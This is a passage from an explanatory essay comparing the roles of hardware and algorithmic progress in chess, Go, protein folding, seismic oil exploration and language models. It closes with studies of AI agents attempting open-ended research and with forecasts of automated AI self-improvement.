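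Thompson and colleagues do give a same-program test for protein folding, and it changes the conclusion. The task is to predict the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. Quanta Magazine described it as one of the few practical problems that resemble a game, because chemists roughly know the rules and the difficulty lies in the number of possible shapes. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the field's regular prediction contest but could find the computing power for only five programs. With so few data points, the 95% range for the gain of 6.7 points runs from about 2 to 11. Two of the five programs are versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, and the figure for the first version's computing power is a guess, set at four times that of a similar program.

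The same-program test used Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers. When its scientists had the program generate ten times as many candidate shapes for each protein, its score rose by 0.3 points out of 100 on the hardest proteins, 0.8 on the middle group and 0.6 on the easiest. (The paper's text gives these gains as 3%, 8% and 6%, which looks like a decimal error, since its results table has the smaller figures.) The regression used the hardest group, where the gain across different programs is about 20 times the gain from giving one program more computing. Rosetta resembles Oleg, the Go program without a search tree, which gained little from extra playouts. The big improvement came when AlphaFold used computing power in a new way, to learn from protein structures that laboratories had already measured.

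The oil result is the weakest. Oil companies use computers to turn seismic echoes into a map of the rock. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its yearly success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. For BP's exploratory offshore wells, they estimate that each tenfold increase in computing adds 43 percentage points to the success rate, while the loss of easy sites lowers it by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Over that period, these estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by 228 percentage points and the loss of easy sites lowered it by 294. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the linear relationship can't hold for the whole period.

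The history of the seismic method is better evidence for the importance of hardware than the regression is. In the late 1970s geophysicists already had the wave equations for a full three-dimensional map, but solving them took too much computing. Faster computers had made three-dimensional surveys possible by 1982, and drillers who use them find oil about 70% of the time, compared with 30% to 35% for those who don't.

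### Software gains in six fields

Grace looked at six areas of algorithms research, including chess and Go, and concluded that gains from better software were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Software would then account for a third to a half of the total gain.

Fields differ widely within that range. In competitions for Boolean satisfiability, where a program looks for true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions, software improved by 5% to 15% a year. Programs for mixed integer programming, a technique used in planning and scheduling, roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, software gains were 14% to 40% as large as hardware gains for Boolean satisfiability and twice as large for mixed integer programming.

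Part of the difference comes from how Grace found the fields. The satisfiability figures come from contests planned in advance, and studies whose problems were chosen afterwards show much faster progress. Mixed integer programming became a well-known example because it had improved so much. Grace also found physics simulations in which hardware accounted for about half the gains, but these had been picked to show off good software. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while the computing power used rose ten-thousand-fold. Grace couldn't tell how much of that increase in computing power came from better machines and how much from using more of them.

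Grace adds that abilities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others, especially when researchers use the measure to guide their work. For example, a speech recogniser's accuracy in one setting is easier to measure than the range of settings in which it works. Chess has had a precise rating scale for the whole history of the field, so by this argument chess programs probably improved faster than most of AI.

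### Chess and Go in forecasts of general AI

People have used the same chess results to support opposite forecasts. Moravec extrapolated the price trend of computers to his estimate of the brain's computing power, and took chess as a sign that performance would follow. On this view, hardware determines when machines reach human-level intelligence. But Hippke's experiments showed that a chess engine from 2016 could match Kasparov on a PC from the mid-1990s. If general intelligence also depends this much on software, fast enough machines may exist long before anyone finds the right algorithm. Whoever found it could then immediately run it on many computers. Forecasters call this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

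Those who favour hardware can reply that the 2016 engine depended on later machines, because its programmers confirmed their improvements in very large numbers of test games. Christiano answered more directly by estimating a 50-fold saving at the 1995 championship. That is a big advantage for better software, but it leaves hardware far from irrelevant.

One reply to Christiano was that software might still change the hardware needed for general AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that such advances could be much less predictable than faster chips. The chess results don't rule this out, because chess programmers had the basic method from the start, so the factor of 50 measures refinements to it. In Go, the program Oleg gained so little from extra playouts that matching a tree-search program by adding more might have taken an astronomical amount of computing. Whether general AI is more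 like chess or Go depends on whether researchers already have the basic method, as chess programmers did with alpha-beta search, or still lack it, as Go programmers did before Monte Carlo tree search.

The same exchange produced a simple model of why hardware's share changes. Suppose a program's strength R depends on its computing power C and on the date t, which stands for accumulated software ideas:

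R = ln(ln C) + t.

The double logarithm makes each doubling worth less than the one before, as Hippke found for Stockfish. If computing power grows exponentially, so that C = e^t, strength rises at the rate

dR/dt = 1/t + 1.

The 1/t term comes from hardware and the 1 from software, so hardware contributes more than software until t = 1 and less afterwards. The formula leaves out all the constants, so it can't be used to date the change, but it is consistent with the fall in hardware's share of chess progress between the 1990s and the 2010s. Hardware's share in one decade of chess is therefore a poor guide to its share in another field, which may be at an earlier or later point on its own curve.

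Grace collected the six case studies for a further purpose, to estimate how quickly an AI could improve itself once it was good enough to do AI research. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, Grace reasoned, such an "intelligence explosion" might take about that long. (Grace also warned that superhuman researchers and heavier investment could make it faster.)

The current version of this argument depends on how much software progress researchers get for their effort. According to a newsletter post by the research group Epoch AI, the usual model predicts that AI systems that do research will improve themselves faster and faster if the returns to research effort are above 1, and that the process will fizzle out if they are below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The model also assumes that researchers can keep improving software without bigger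 computers. If better methods help only on bigger machines, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips could still get stuck.

### Algorithms that gain from scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is true of language models. Its measure is similar to the one Christiano proposed for chess. If an old method needs C training operations to reach some level and a new method needs only C/f(C), then the gain from the new method is f(C), which can depend on C, as it did for Christiano's hypothetical engines.

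Researchers trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in computing, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, so their effects partly overlapped.

By contrast, the gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, grew with the number of operations. Epoch AI reads the gain from the paper's graphs as 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extend the lines to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 operations, and get the following breakdown.

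| Change | Factor by which it cut the computing needed in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between network size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

An earlier study had estimated the total gain at 22,000-fold. Measured logarithmically, the two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the new total. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress might come to a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years of Moore's law.

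A Transformer is worth a factor of about 6 on a small compute budget and hundreds on a large one. This supports the complements view much more strongly than the Swedish chess ratings do, since hardware and software gains were roughly additive there. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the progress the Transformer produced by itself. A researcher with a small computer also might not notice that an idea is important, as could have happened with Stockfish's pruning.

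Even the rate of software progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but bigger budgets can produce that growth without any new ideas. The same models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size, so their yearly growth against that baseline is zero.

The study's main weakness is its long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern models about five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues add that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers, so the measured gap between them may be too wide. Epoch AI also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better training data, which the experiments left out. Better data would explain why models kept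 improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

### Tasks without a score

Developers of language models now use a version of AlphaGo's method wherever a computer can check the answer. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* presents AlphaGo as still the cleanest example of search, learning from experience and self-play working together. It also notes that the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, deserve credit for a result. AlphaGo Zero mostly avoided this problem because its search suggested a better move at every turn.

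*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Progress on verifiable tasks has been rapid, as one would expect from games. The paper's main evidence on open-ended tasks is a study of AI research.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors reviewed both results and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Other agents had beaten human experts at narrower research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model faster.

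More computing would probably not have saved these two papers. Both agents stopped with more than half their $3,000 unspent and hours left. In that respect they were like GNU Go, which played the same moves however fast its machine was. The agents also had a score of sorts, since AI reviewers criticised their drafts dozens of times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. A chess program tries another move when a move scores badly, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

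*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports a related pattern in models from 2024 and 2025. On AI research tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had little time and worse when both had a lot, so people gained more from each extra hour. Teams of agents also did worse than their best member, which is a more extreme version of the losses chess programmers saw when they added processors.

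Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading a machine's work and may have preferred their own approach. A second agent, built on a different company's model, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that slower change in people and organisations will limit its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They ask what prevents developers from doing more of this testing by computer simulation. An accurate enough simulation would give drug testing one of the features that made chess and Go benefit so much from faster machines, though researchers would first need real patients to check its accuracy.
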